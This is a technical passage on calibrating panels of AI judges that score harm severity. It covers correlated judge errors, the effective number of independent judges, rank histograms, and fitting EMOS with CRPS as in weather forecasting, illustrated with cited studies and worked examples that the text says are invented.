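Nine such judges are worth about two independent ones. Five would be worth 1.95, and even an unlimited number only 1/0.391 = 2.56.

An invented example shows where the limit comes from. Let a judge's error on the 0 to 10 scale have three parts: one that all models share (variance 1.0), one specific to the model (1.5) and random noise between samples (0.36, as in Yagubyan's data). Scores from two different models then have an error correlation of 1.0/2.86 = 0.35. With nine calls per item, the developer could spend them in several ways:

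| Panel | Error variance of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One model, nine samples | 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.04 = 2.54 | 1.59 |
| Three models, three samples each | 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.04 = 1.54 | 1.24 |
| Nine models, one sample each | 1.0 + 0.17 + 0.04 = 1.21 | 1.10 |

More models help more than more samples, but no panel drawn from these models gets the standard deviation below 1.

A judge's error on severity is its score minus the human label, so noise in the label enters every judge's error and raises the measured correlation φ, making the judges look more alike than they are. Suppose five judges' errors against the pool mean have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.3, so the five are worth 2.3 independent judges. If the developer checks them against one person's rating, which adds noise with a variance of 4 to every judge's error, the measured correlation rises to (0.6 + 4)/(2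 + 4) = 0.77 and the five seem to be worth only 1.2. The correlation is best measured on items that several people have rated.

### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges classified 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI sets, and the majority answer of the 100 human annotators counted as correct. Two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, contain sentence pairs like those in Lail's experiment, while AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

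Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the same judges erred independently, given each item's correct answer and, for ChaosNLI, how much people disagreed about it.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
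| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item. Item difficulty explains little of this, since the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges even when at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on the answer. By the same measure, ten human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators.

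Changing the procedure hardly helped. On MNLI, the effective number was 2.17 with a reworded prompt, 2.15 with the options in reverse order and 2.17 at a temperature of 0.5. When the judges reasoned in writing first, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the majority vote's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Picking models from different developers didn't make their errors much more independent either. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 on average when they came from different ones. The pair with the most correlated errors, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. Liu and colleagues found that three small judges from different model families did worse than three chosen based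 on earlier results.

For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised accuracy on MNLI. A weaker judge can make an average less accurate when its errors correlate strongly with a better judge's. If the better judge's severity errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the weaker judge's have 2.0, and the two correlate at 0.2, the error of their plain average has a standard deviation of 1.36, so adding the weaker judge helps. At a correlation of 0.6, it is 1.57, which is worse than using the better judge alone.

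Kohli found that weighting the judges differently only partly fixes this, although in principle it should work. Kohli tried weights based on each judge's accuracy and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the judges' error rates from their votes alone. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote by independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between the judges' errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

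Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote goes further than the evidence, because the effective number describes an equally weighted average. If a shared error affects one judge's score twice as much as another's, subtracting the first score from double the second cancels the error completely. Such weights are difficult to estimate reliably. Liu and colleagues had some success with six small models on ten combinations of dataset and score scale. The mean rank correlation with human labels was 0.304 with equal weights, 0.341 with fixed weights that allowed for correlated errors, and 0.383 with weights that changed with each item. The best single judge for each combination also averaged 0.341, and the lead of the item-specific weights over it was inconclusive until the researchers added six more combinations.

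All four of Kohli's tests are classification tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong. Errors in severity scores also have a size and a direction, so averaging can partly cancel errors in opposite directions. The correlation for severity scores could be higher or lower than 0.39, so a developer has to measure it.

### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

Newer models show a similar pattern on graded scales. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a judge that returns probabilities instead of text. On all seven datasets with ordered ratings, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The three language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on those datasets, compared with about 50% expected if the judges' errors were independent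 apart from a shared tendency to score too low. Combining the judges' verdicts never clearly beat the best single judge.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement among AI judges with agreement among people. Three people and five models rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters.

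| Question | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer meet the task's checkable requirements? | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Does it contain hallucinations? | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the last two questions as subjective. On these, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. Severity ratings are probably more like these two questions than the first.

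Mukherjee and colleagues then tested how far averaging more judges would help, using the mean of two people as the target and the third person for comparison. They report angles, whose cosines give these correlations:

| Question | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
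| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging helped considerably, and on the task requirements five judges did better than a person. But nearly all the gain came from the first five judges, and on the subjective questions even an unlimited panel would do slightly worse than one more human rater.

Even a regression on all the judges' scores left 55% of the variance in human scores unexplained for the task requirements and about 80% for the subjective questions. On a second benchmark, which covered health advice, it explained almost none of the variance. Some of the unexplained variance comes from the human scores themselves. If the target was the mean of three people whose scores correlate at 0.36, about 37% of its variance is their own noise and disagreement. For the subjective questions, that leaves more than 40% that a better panel might have explained.

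The same paper reports that judges' scores had only 69% to 78% of the spread of human scores. This ratio describes how much of the scale a single judge uses across different items, not how far several judges disagree on one item, so it isn't evidence that panels are underdispersed. It also doesn't show whether disagreement between judges predicts error.

### Judges on safety tasks

Judges agree much more about some kinds of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six models judged whether a chatbot's answers were safe. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.60 for 56 English requests about violence, crime and similar topics, but −0.04 for 300 requests that sought regulated advice, such as financial advice, or automated decisions about people. The first group was easier to judge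 because the chatbot mostly refused those requests.

The judges still agreed on the advice roughly 74% of the time, which shows that raw agreement can be misleading. Two judges that each call 95% of answers safe at random would agree on 90.5% of them.

One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. That is a disagreement about policy, and adding judges won't settle it. The developer should state the policy in the rubric before measuring anything.

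*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a panel of judges by comparing it with expert labels. The benchmark tests how chatbots respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Three clinicians checked responses to 75 of its conversations against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply offered a crisis line, and their majority votes produced 2,908 judgments. The researchers then tried all 455 possible three-judge panels from 15 models.

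The best of the 455 three-judge panels combined Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its agreement with a clinician averaged a kappa of 0.732, compared with 0.640 between two clinicians. This comparison somewhat favors the panel, because a majority vote of three averages out noise that remains in a single clinician's labels. The top panel could also have scored well partly by luck, so Rein and colleagues repeated the search with some conversations held out. The held-out kappa was still 0.721 to 0.726.

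The exact choice of panel mattered little. The top panel led the runner-up by 0.001, far less than the margin of error, and fell to 14th place when the researchers left out one type of criterion. The 308th-ranked panel, which shared no judges with the top one, put the 25 tested chatbots in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.996) but scored them 4.5 percentage points lower on average. For severity, this suggests that a developer can swap panels without changing the order much, but would need to refit the predictive distribution after any swap.

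Llama 4 Maverick was on the winning panel even though it came last of the 25 chatbots at answering the distressed users. Skill at a task seems to be a poor guide to how much a model adds as a judge. However, the panel was chosen using yes-or-no criteria, so it might not be the best one for judging severity.

### The case for a panel and a way to choose one

According to Kohli, Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges across six datasets. Kohli found that the best judge often beats the panel. This doesn't refute the case for panels, because a developer can identify the best judge only after collecting labels, and the best judge on MNLI may not be the best on harm. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, averaging across judges was clearly better than using a typical judge. A panel of a few models is a reasonable default, as long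 as nobody treats its size as a measure of confidence.

A developer could choose one as follows:

1. Write the rubric for the chosen outcome and fix each candidate's version, prompt and score range. It is worth trying several ranges, because each of the five that Liu and colleagues tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, was the best in at least one setting.
2. Have each candidate score about 50 items ten times to estimate its noise. In the invented example above, noise makes up 13% of the error variance of one score and 5% for the average of three, so more than three samples would be wasteful.
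3. Score a random sample of items that several people have rated, and adjust each judge to the human scale. Then compute the error correlations and the effective number, both overall and for each type of harm. Kohli's estimates settled at about 200 to 300 items, but types of harm with few items will give rough figures.
4. Start with the judge that has the smallest error. Add the candidate that most improves the combined prediction on held-out items, even if it is a weak judge alone, and stop when the improvement is within the margin of error.
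5. Repeat the whole search on different splits of the data, as Rein and colleagues did. If several panels are nearly tied, take the cheapest one whose model versions will stay available.

The search will probably stop at three to five models. In Kohli's data, five judges provided 90% of the effective number of independent opinions that all nine did, and fitting a larger panel requires more labels.

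## Testing whether disagreement predicts error, as it does in weather ensembles

Weather forecasters trust an ensemble more when its members agree, because a wider spread usually means a larger error. EMOS relies on this link when it uses the spread to set the width of a forecast. Disagreement among AI judges may not predict error in the same way, so a developer has to test whether it does before trusting a panel more when its judges agree.

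### Where a weather ensemble's spread comes from

The atmosphere is chaotic, and forecast errors grow non-linearly with time (Lorenz, 1969 and 1982, cited in Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, *Xaurora*, 2026). How fast they grow depends on the weather. A small error in the position of a young Atlantic storm can change whether the forecast has it hitting Ireland or France three days later, while an error of the same size under a settled area of high pressure may hardly matter.

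An ensemble reproduces the growth of forecast errors. The weather centre perturbs the model's starting state by about as much as that state might be wrong, and it may also vary the model's approximations of processes too small for its grid, such as those inside clouds. Suppose the starting temperature is off by 0.2°C. If errors grow by a factor of 1.5 a day, the error after three days is 0.7°C, and if they grow by a factor of 2.5, it is 3.1°C. Perturbations of 0.2°C grow by the same factors, so the ensemble members scatter widely on days when the forecast is likely to be badly wrong.

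No such process connects the judges' disagreement to their error, though a vague or borderline item may well increase both.

### How large the error should be for a given spread

If the truth behaves like one more member of an m-member ensemble, then on a given day the truth and the members are all independent draws from one distribution with variance v.

1. The truth varies around the distribution's mean with variance v.
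2. The average of the m members varies around the same mean with variance v/m.
3. The squared difference between the two is therefore v + v/m on average, or v(m + 1)/m.
4. The members' sample variance s² (the squared distances from their average, added up and divided by m − 1) is v on average.

Combining the last two steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar x)^2\right]=\frac{m+1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\right]$$

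where y is the truth and x̄ the members' average. The draws don't have to be independent. If every pair among the truth and the members has the same covariance c, then v − c replaces v on both sides. The condition is exchangeability, which means that the truth must be as closely related to each member as the members are to each other.

For the panel of 4, 5 and 7, the sample variance is 2.33. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 3.11, so the typical error would be about 1.8 points if a human label behaved like a fourth judge. The variance of three scores is a very rough estimate, so this comparison only makes sense when averaged over many items.

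### When the judges share an error

A simple model shows what goes wrong when the label doesn't behave like another judge. Suppose that, after score adjustment removes any constant bias, each judge's score is the label plus two errors. One error, with variance τ², is shared by all judges on an item, and the other, with variance σ², is specific to each judge. This τ² is different from the one in Lail's formula, which measures disagreement between raters.

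Averaging m judges reduces only their individual errors, so the expected squared error of the average is τ² + σ²/m, where τ² comes from the error all the judges share and σ² from each judge's individual error. The shared error shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the differences between them, so the sample variance of the scores is only σ² on average.

With τ = 1.5, σ = 1 and nine judges, the squared error is 2.25 + 0.11 = 2.36, so the typical error is 1.54, while the spread is 1. Using a hundred judges would reduce the typical error only to 1.50. The nine judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of judges.

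Shared errors don't always make the spread too small. For nine scores per item, the table compares the actual error with the error that the identity predicts from the spread. The last row shows the invented model from the previous section, sampled nine times.

| Panel | Shared error (τ) | Own error (σ) | Error predicted from spread | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
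| Equal shared and own errors | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Larger shared errors | 1.5 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.54 |
| One model, nine samples | 1.58 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

The correlation between two judges' errors is τ²/(τ² + σ²). The spread is too large when this correlation is below 0.5 (τ < σ) and too small when it is above 0.5 (τ > σ).

Noise in the label counts as shared error here. In the previous section's example, five judges' errors against a pool mean had a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.3, which makes τ² = 0.6 and σ² = 1.4. The identity gives an expected error of 1.30, but the judges' average misses the pool mean by only 0.94, so their scores are too spread out for that target. If the target is instead one person's rating, with a noise variance of 4, the error is 2.21 and the same scores are not spread out enough.

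A spread that is too large or too small by a constant factor is easy to correct. If the spread doesn't rise and fall with the error from item to item, the problem is more serious, because no rescaling can make it useful. The two tests below check for these problems separately.

### Ranking the label among the scores

The rank histogram tests whether the label behaves like one more score.

1. Adjust the scores to the human scale, so that constant bias doesn't distort the result.
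2. For each labelled item, sort the m scores and find the label's rank among them, from 1 (below every score) to m + 1 (above every score).
3. Count how often each rank occurs.

If the label behaves like another judge, it is equally likely to take any rank among the judges' scores, and the histogram of its ranks is flat. A U shape means that the label falls outside the range of scores too often, so the panel is underdispersed. A hump in the middle means that the panel is overdispersed, and a slope means that it is biased.

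Ties are rare for temperatures but common for whole-number severities. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, break them at random, which is the right approach for judges too. If the scores are 5, 5 and 6 and the label is 5, the label's rank is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Always choosing the lowest rank would create a slope that looks like bias. Adding a third of a count to each of the three ranks gives the same result on average without the extra randomness.

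When the label is a pool mean, the developer should round it to the judges' scale before ranking it. Otherwise, if all the judges give 5 and the pool mean is 5.4, the label gets the top rank only because it wasn't rounded.

Suppose that a panel of three judges produces these invented results on 400 items:

| Rank of the label | Items | Share | Share if flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (below all scores) | 130 | 32.5% | 25% |
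| 2 | 70 | 17.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 80 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 (above all scores) | 120 | 30% | 25% |

The label falls outside the judges' range on 62.5% of items, instead of the 50% expected from a flat histogram. Chance would move that figure by only about 2.5 percentage points, so this panel is clearly underdispersed. Kocsis and Baran summarise a histogram with a reliability index, which adds up the absolute differences between each bin's share and the share it would have if the histogram were flat. Here the index is 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.25, and a flat histogram would score 0.

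The shared-error model with τ = 1.5 and σ = 1 gives almost the same result for three judges, with 62% of labels outside the range if the errors are normal. For nine judges, it gives 36% instead of the expected 20%. This relative difference is larger than for three judges, so underdispersion is easier to detect in a larger panel.

A U shape alone doesn't prove that the judges share a mistake, since noisy labels also produce one. When several people have rated each item, the developer can estimate the variance of the noise in their mean rating, as in the section on labels, and subtract it from the squared error before concluding that the judges are at fault.

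A flat histogram can also be misleading, because a panel can produce one even when its disagreement on an item doesn't help predict its error on that item. When τ equals σ, the ranks are uniform even though half of each judge's error variance is shared. If both are also the same for every item, the differences in spread between items are due to chance.

### Grouping items by spread

A more direct test is to sort the labelled items by spread, divide them into three or more equal-sized groups, and compare the root-mean-square spread in each group with the root-mean-square error of the panel's average. The table shows what nine judges would produce under three assumptions about the shared error.

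| Spread | Error if the label behaves like another judge | Error if the shared error is always 1.5 | Error if the shared error is 1.5 times the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.51 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.30 |

In the last column, the spread is too small but still useful, because multiplying it by about 1.5 gives the right error everywhere. In the column before it, the error hardly changes with the spread, so the developer would do better to ignore the spread and give every item's distribution the same width.

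With few judges, the measured spread varies widely by chance, which makes a real relationship between disagreement and error look weaker than it is. If the true spread of three judges were 1 on every item, a tenth of the items would have a measured spread below 0.32 and a tenth above 1.52. For nine judges, these figures would be 0.66 and 1.29.

Constant differences in strictness between models, like those Dalerci and colleagues found, also add spread unrelated to the item being scored, so the developer should adjust each judge's scores separately before computing the spread.

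Spread and error both tend to be smaller near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so they can be correlated even if disagreement adds no information beyond the average score. Comparing items with similar average scores avoids this problem. A more formal check would be to compare the fit of an EMOS model with and without the spread.

A single correlation between the spread and the absolute error is hard to interpret, because it is low even for a perfect ensemble. If the true spread is 0.5, 1 or 1.5 with equal probability and the errors are normal with exactly that standard deviation, the correlation is only 0.45. An ensemble whose spread never varies would have no correlation, even if it were perfectly calibrated.

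About 100 items per group are enough to estimate the typical error to within roughly 7%, so 300 labelled items can distinguish the patterns in the table. They can't reveal rare problems. Consider an invented mixture of items, again with nine judges:

| Kind of item | Share of items | Shared error | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous | 35% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
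| Shared blind spot | 5% | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.00 |

The test would show that disagreement predicts error, since the typical error is 1.58 for items with a wide spread and 0.98 for the rest. But the largest errors are all among the items on which the judges agree. Blind spots make up one in 13 of those items but account for 73% of their squared error. The predictive distribution for an item with a narrow spread therefore needs longer tails than a normal curve.

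### What disagreement among judges has predicted so far

The clearest evidence comes from classification. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the sentence pairs they agreed on unanimously and 63.1% of those they split on. Disagreement helped predict error, but one unanimous verdict in 11 was still wrong. Some of the gap in accuracy probably comes from the labels, because the human majority answer is less certain for pairs that people also disagree on.

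Evidence on graded scores is thinner. Li, Filippov and colleagues (*How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, 2026) came closest to the test a developer needs. They had 14 models grade student answers to 14 questions five times each, mostly on a scale of 0 to 3, and checked whether 14 measures of variation ranked the answers by the size of the grading error. The best measure on average was the entropy of the five grades, which is 0 when all five agree and rises as they spread over more grades. It beat more elaborate measures that compared the wording of the judge's explanations. On the two public datasets, however, those measures did better than entropy for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader. The overall results are average ranks, so they show which measure was best but not how well it predicted error.

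Entropy also doesn't depend on the distance between grades. Grades of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 have the same entropy as 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, although the variance of the second set is nine times as large. The benchmark treats grades as categories on the grounds that the steps between them aren't comparable. Variance seems a better starting point for severity, because confusing a 2 with a 9 is much worse than confusing it with a 3.

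Repeated samples from one model can be nearly useless for estimating error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older models scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Answers with three identical scores | Average absolute error | Average bias | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 27.7 | +23.0 | 0.28 |
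| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 18.6 | +9.5 | 0.34 |

Noisy labels can't explain this, because each answer had nine human ratings and the raters' scores correlated at 0.97 on average. Score adjustment would remove the bias, but large errors would remain because the correlations are low. A spread that is zero on more than 90% of items can't show which items have those errors.

Panels of different models can share errors too. In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues asked 23 models from 10 providers and 247 people in Britain to rate, on a five-point scale, whether associations such as "Jewish" with "financial profession" reinforce a harmful stereotype. The models' ratings broadly followed the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.62). But models from different providers shared the same errors, underrating stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and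 overrating those about gender. A panel of these models would tend to agree on such items and be wrong in the same direction. Because these errors are predictable, a developer can adjust scores separately for each category of harm that has enough labels.

Judges can also underuse the same part of the scale. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, people put 36% of their ratings of learners' essays at the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4% there. Jev's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones on that dataset, though it was better than chance on the other six datasets with ordered ratings. If judges avoided the top of a severity scale in the same way, they could agree closely on a 6 for items that people rate 9.

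Disagreement among judges may also predict disagreement among people. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges scored answers to riddles from 0 to 3, and human raters disagreed more often on the answers that divided the judges. Judge disagreement would therefore help if the target is one person's rating. However, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and each rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one.

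However, AI judges can agree on an item that sharply divides people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion but omitted a decisive citation. Three AI judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, while three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. All six noticed the omission, but the marking rules didn't specify how serious it was. The judges' average of 5.7 predicts the examiners' average of 5.3 well, but a distribution centred on 5.7 with a standard deviation of only 0.3 would predict an individual examiner's score very poorly. The study chose this answer because it was contested, so the example can't show how common such cases are.

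None of these studies groups graded items by how much a panel of different models disagreed and reports the error in each group. Developers should therefore treat disagreement as a promising predictor of error that they still need to test on their own labels.

### Weather models without equations of motion

Recent AI weather models learn from past weather data instead of solving the equations of motion, so they offer a way to check whether post-processing works for weather forecasts only because physics produces the spread.

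Kocsis and Baran compared the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with its AI ensemble, which became operational in July 2025. They tested wind speed forecasts for 9,246 weather stations on 79 days that autumn. Both ensembles had 50 members and were strongly underdispersed, with U-shaped rank histograms. The raw AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Applying EMOS with the same formula to both improved them substantially and removed most of the difference. The remaining difference was statistically significant only for the first four forecast days and day 15. Both ensembles' raw forecasts were worse than climatology throughout, but their corrected forecasts beat it up to day 11.

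EMOS therefore doesn't need a physics-based model. But the AI ensemble's developers did train it to minimise the CRPS, which is lowest on average when the spread matches the errors. The model learns from millions of examples how far its members should differ in each situation. Walt and colleagues report that comparing just two members at a time is enough for such training. Judges receive no training of this kind, although a developer with enough labels could in principle fine-tune one so that the spread of its repeated scores matches its errors.

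It is less clear whether AI weather models reproduce the growth of small errors. Walt and colleagues note that the first generation of these models, which produced a single forecast, gave blurred forecasts at longer ranges because of how they were trained. A blurred forecast resembles an average of several possible storms, so perturbed runs of such a model would presumably drift apart too slowly. Their model adds random noise at every step and carries some of it into the next, which keeps the ensemble members diverging.

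Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, trained 29 neural networks separately and ran each from 256 perturbed starting states, chosen to contain the errors that grow fastest in that day's weather. In a smaller version of this ensemble, the ratio of spread to error reached about 1 for all variables by day 10. The 29 networks resemble a panel of judges, but the result doesn't show that training several models is enough to make spread match error, because the perturbed starting states supplied part of the spread.

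A good distribution may not need an ensemble. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) took the European Centre's single high-resolution forecast and used its past errors to turn each value into a distribution. The CRPS of these distributions was very close to that of the Centre's operational ensemble. The comparison slightly favours the single forecast, because the method was fitted and scored on the same data and the ensemble had no post-processing. The result still suggests that a record of past errors can replace much of the information in an ensemble's spread. If disagreement among a panel of judges turns out not to predict error, labelled items can still be used to set the width of the distribution.

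### Climate models as a closer comparison

Climate science uses two kinds of ensemble, which correspond to two kinds of judge panel. In one, researchers run a single climate model many times from slightly different starting states. Mahesh and colleagues mention a 100-member example and explain that researchers use such ensembles to separate natural variability from long-term trends. The spread among the runs contains no information about the model's mistakes, just as the spread among repeated scores from one judge contains none about that judge's bias.

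The other kind collects models from research centres around the world. These models are not independent, because centres borrow code from one another, use similar approximations for clouds and check their work against the same observations. The collection contains whatever models happened to exist, not a sample chosen to represent the range of possible climates. The same is true of most panels of AI judges, whose developers draw on overlapping training data and similar methods. In both cases, readers can easily mistake the range of the results for the range of what might be true.

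Climate scientists can't yet check projections for 2100 against observations, so they commonly treat one model as the truth and test how well the others predict it. The same test on AI judges needs no human labels, but it can't detect mistakes that all the judges share. In the example with τ = 1.5 and σ = 1, eight judges would predict the ninth judge's score with a typical error of 1.06, exactly what their spread implies, so the panel would look perfectly calibrated. But their typical error against the human label would be 1.54. Only human labels can reveal the shared mistakes, and a developer can collect a few hundred in weeks.

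## Fitting ensemble model output statistics to judge scores

EMOS needs few labels because it has few coefficients. It is a regression that turns the mean and variance of a panel's scores into a normal distribution for the human label y:

$$y\sim\mathcal{N}\left(a+b\,\bar x,\;c+d\,s^2\right)$$

Here x̄ is the panel's mean and s² is its sample variance. The coefficients a and b map the mean onto the human scale, while c and d set the width of the distribution and can't be negative. Weather researchers still use this form. *COBASE* (Flos, François and colleagues, 2025) fits these four coefficients to temperature forecasts for Austria and the Netherlands, using the previous 30 days each time.

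Suppose five judges score an item 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and an earlier fit gave a = −0.6, b = 0.9, c = 1.2 and d = 0.8. These numbers are invented.

1. The panel mean is 27/5 = 5.4. The squared distances from it add up to 5.2, so the sample variance is 5.2/4 = 1.3.
2. The predicted mean is −0.6 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.26.
3. The predicted variance is 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 2.24, so the standard deviation is 1.50.
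4. A severity of 7 is (7 − 4.26)/1.50 = 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of at least 7 is 3.4%.

A normal curve with the panel's own mean and variance would give 8.0%. EMOS gives a lower risk even though its distribution is wider, because these judges score too harshly. The two corrections work in opposite directions here:

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of 7 or more |
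|---|---|---|---|
| Raw panel | 5.40 | 1.14 | 8.0% |
| Only the mean corrected | 4.26 | 1.14 | 0.8% |
| Only the variance corrected | 5.40 | 1.50 | 14.3% |
| EMOS | 4.26 | 1.50 | 3.4% |

The 3.4% is right for a label, such as a pool mean, that can fall anywhere on the scale. If the label is one person's whole-number rating, a 7 covers everything from 6.5 to 7.5, so the threshold should be 6.5 and the probability is 6.7%.

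### What the width coefficients absorb

The shared-error model shows what c and d stand for. In that model, the average of m judges has an expected squared error of τ² + σ²/m (shared plus individual error), and the panel's variance estimates only σ². If τ is the same for every item while σ varies, the best coefficients are therefore c = τ² and d = 1/m. For nine judges whose mean needs no further correction, the patterns from the spread test correspond to these values:

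| How the judges err | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| The label behaves like another judge | 0 | 1.11 |
| The shared error is always 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| The shared error is 1.5 times the spread | 0 | 2.36 |

Average calibration therefore doesn't require independent judges. In the extreme case, all nine judges are copies of one model and give identical scores to each item. The spread is then zero on every item, so c alone sets the predicted variance. If the adjusted scores typically miss the label by 1.6 points, the fitted c is about 2.6, the square of 1.6, and the predicted variance is right on average.

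The spread that EMOS predicts may be right only on average. Suppose the typical error is 0.5 on the easy half of the items and 2.5 on the hard half, and the judges' scores can't be used to tell the two halves apart. EMOS then gives every item a standard deviation of about 1.8. Its 80% intervals contain the label 82% of the time overall, but nearly always on the easy items and only 64% of the time on the hard ones.

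Disagreement between judges can be informative even when d is small, because a variance computed from only a few scores is noisy. If the true spread were 0.5, 1 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the squared error were exactly proportional to its square, a straight line fitted to the squared errors using the variance of three scores would have only a quarter of the true slope, and c would be larger to make up the difference. With nine judges, the line would have 57% of the true slope.

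### Choosing the coefficients

Gneiting and colleagues choose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS on past cases. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS integral has an exact solution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left\{z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right\},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. If the item above turns out to have a label of 3, then z = −0.84, the bracket comes to 0.50 and the CRPS is 0.75. The raw panel's normal curve would have scored 1.77. With a label of 6, though, the raw curve would have done better, at 0.39 against 1.08. One item says little, so the fit averages over all the labelled ones:

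1. Regress the labels on the panel means by least squares. The line gives starting values for a and b, and the variance of its residuals gives one for c.
2. Write d as δ² so that it can't become negative, and start δ at a small positive number. At exactly zero the average CRPS doesn't respond to small changes in δ, so an optimiser that follows slopes would stay there.
3. Compute every item's mean, standard deviation and CRPS, and let a standard optimiser adjust the coefficients until the average stops falling.
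4. Repeat from several starting points and keep the best result, because the search can end in a local minimum.

The older alternative, maximum likelihood, minimises the logarithmic score on the same items, so it gives large misses more weight. An error of five standard deviations adds about seven times as much to the CRPS as an error of one, but 25 times as much to the squared term of the logarithmic score. Gneiting and colleagues compared the two methods using intervals with a nominal coverage of 66.7%. For temperature, the maximum likelihood intervals were too wide and covered 72.7% of the observations, against 68.6% for minimum CRPS. They call minimum CRPS clearly better, which seems fair for coverage, but the average CRPS differed by only 0.6% for temperature and less than 0.1% for air pressure.

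For rare severe harm, maximum likelihood may even be the better choice. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 with equal probability, but the model must use a single standard deviation for all of them. With plenty of labels, maximum likelihood would give 1.08 and minimum CRPS would give 0.96. The true chance of a label at least 2.74 points above the prediction (the distance from 4.26 to 7) is 1.2% on average. The maximum likelihood estimate would be 0.6% and the minimum CRPS estimate 0.2%. Both are too low, but the minimum CRPS estimate is too low by a factor of more than five. A developer could fit the model both ways and compare the results at the threshold that matters.

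### The original test

The Washington ensemble consisted of five runs of one regional model, with starting conditions from different sources. Gneiting and colleagues forecast air pressure and temperature 48 hours ahead over the Pacific Northwest. For each forecast date, they refitted EMOS on the 40 most recent days with data. They tested the forecasts on 39 days between April and June 2000.

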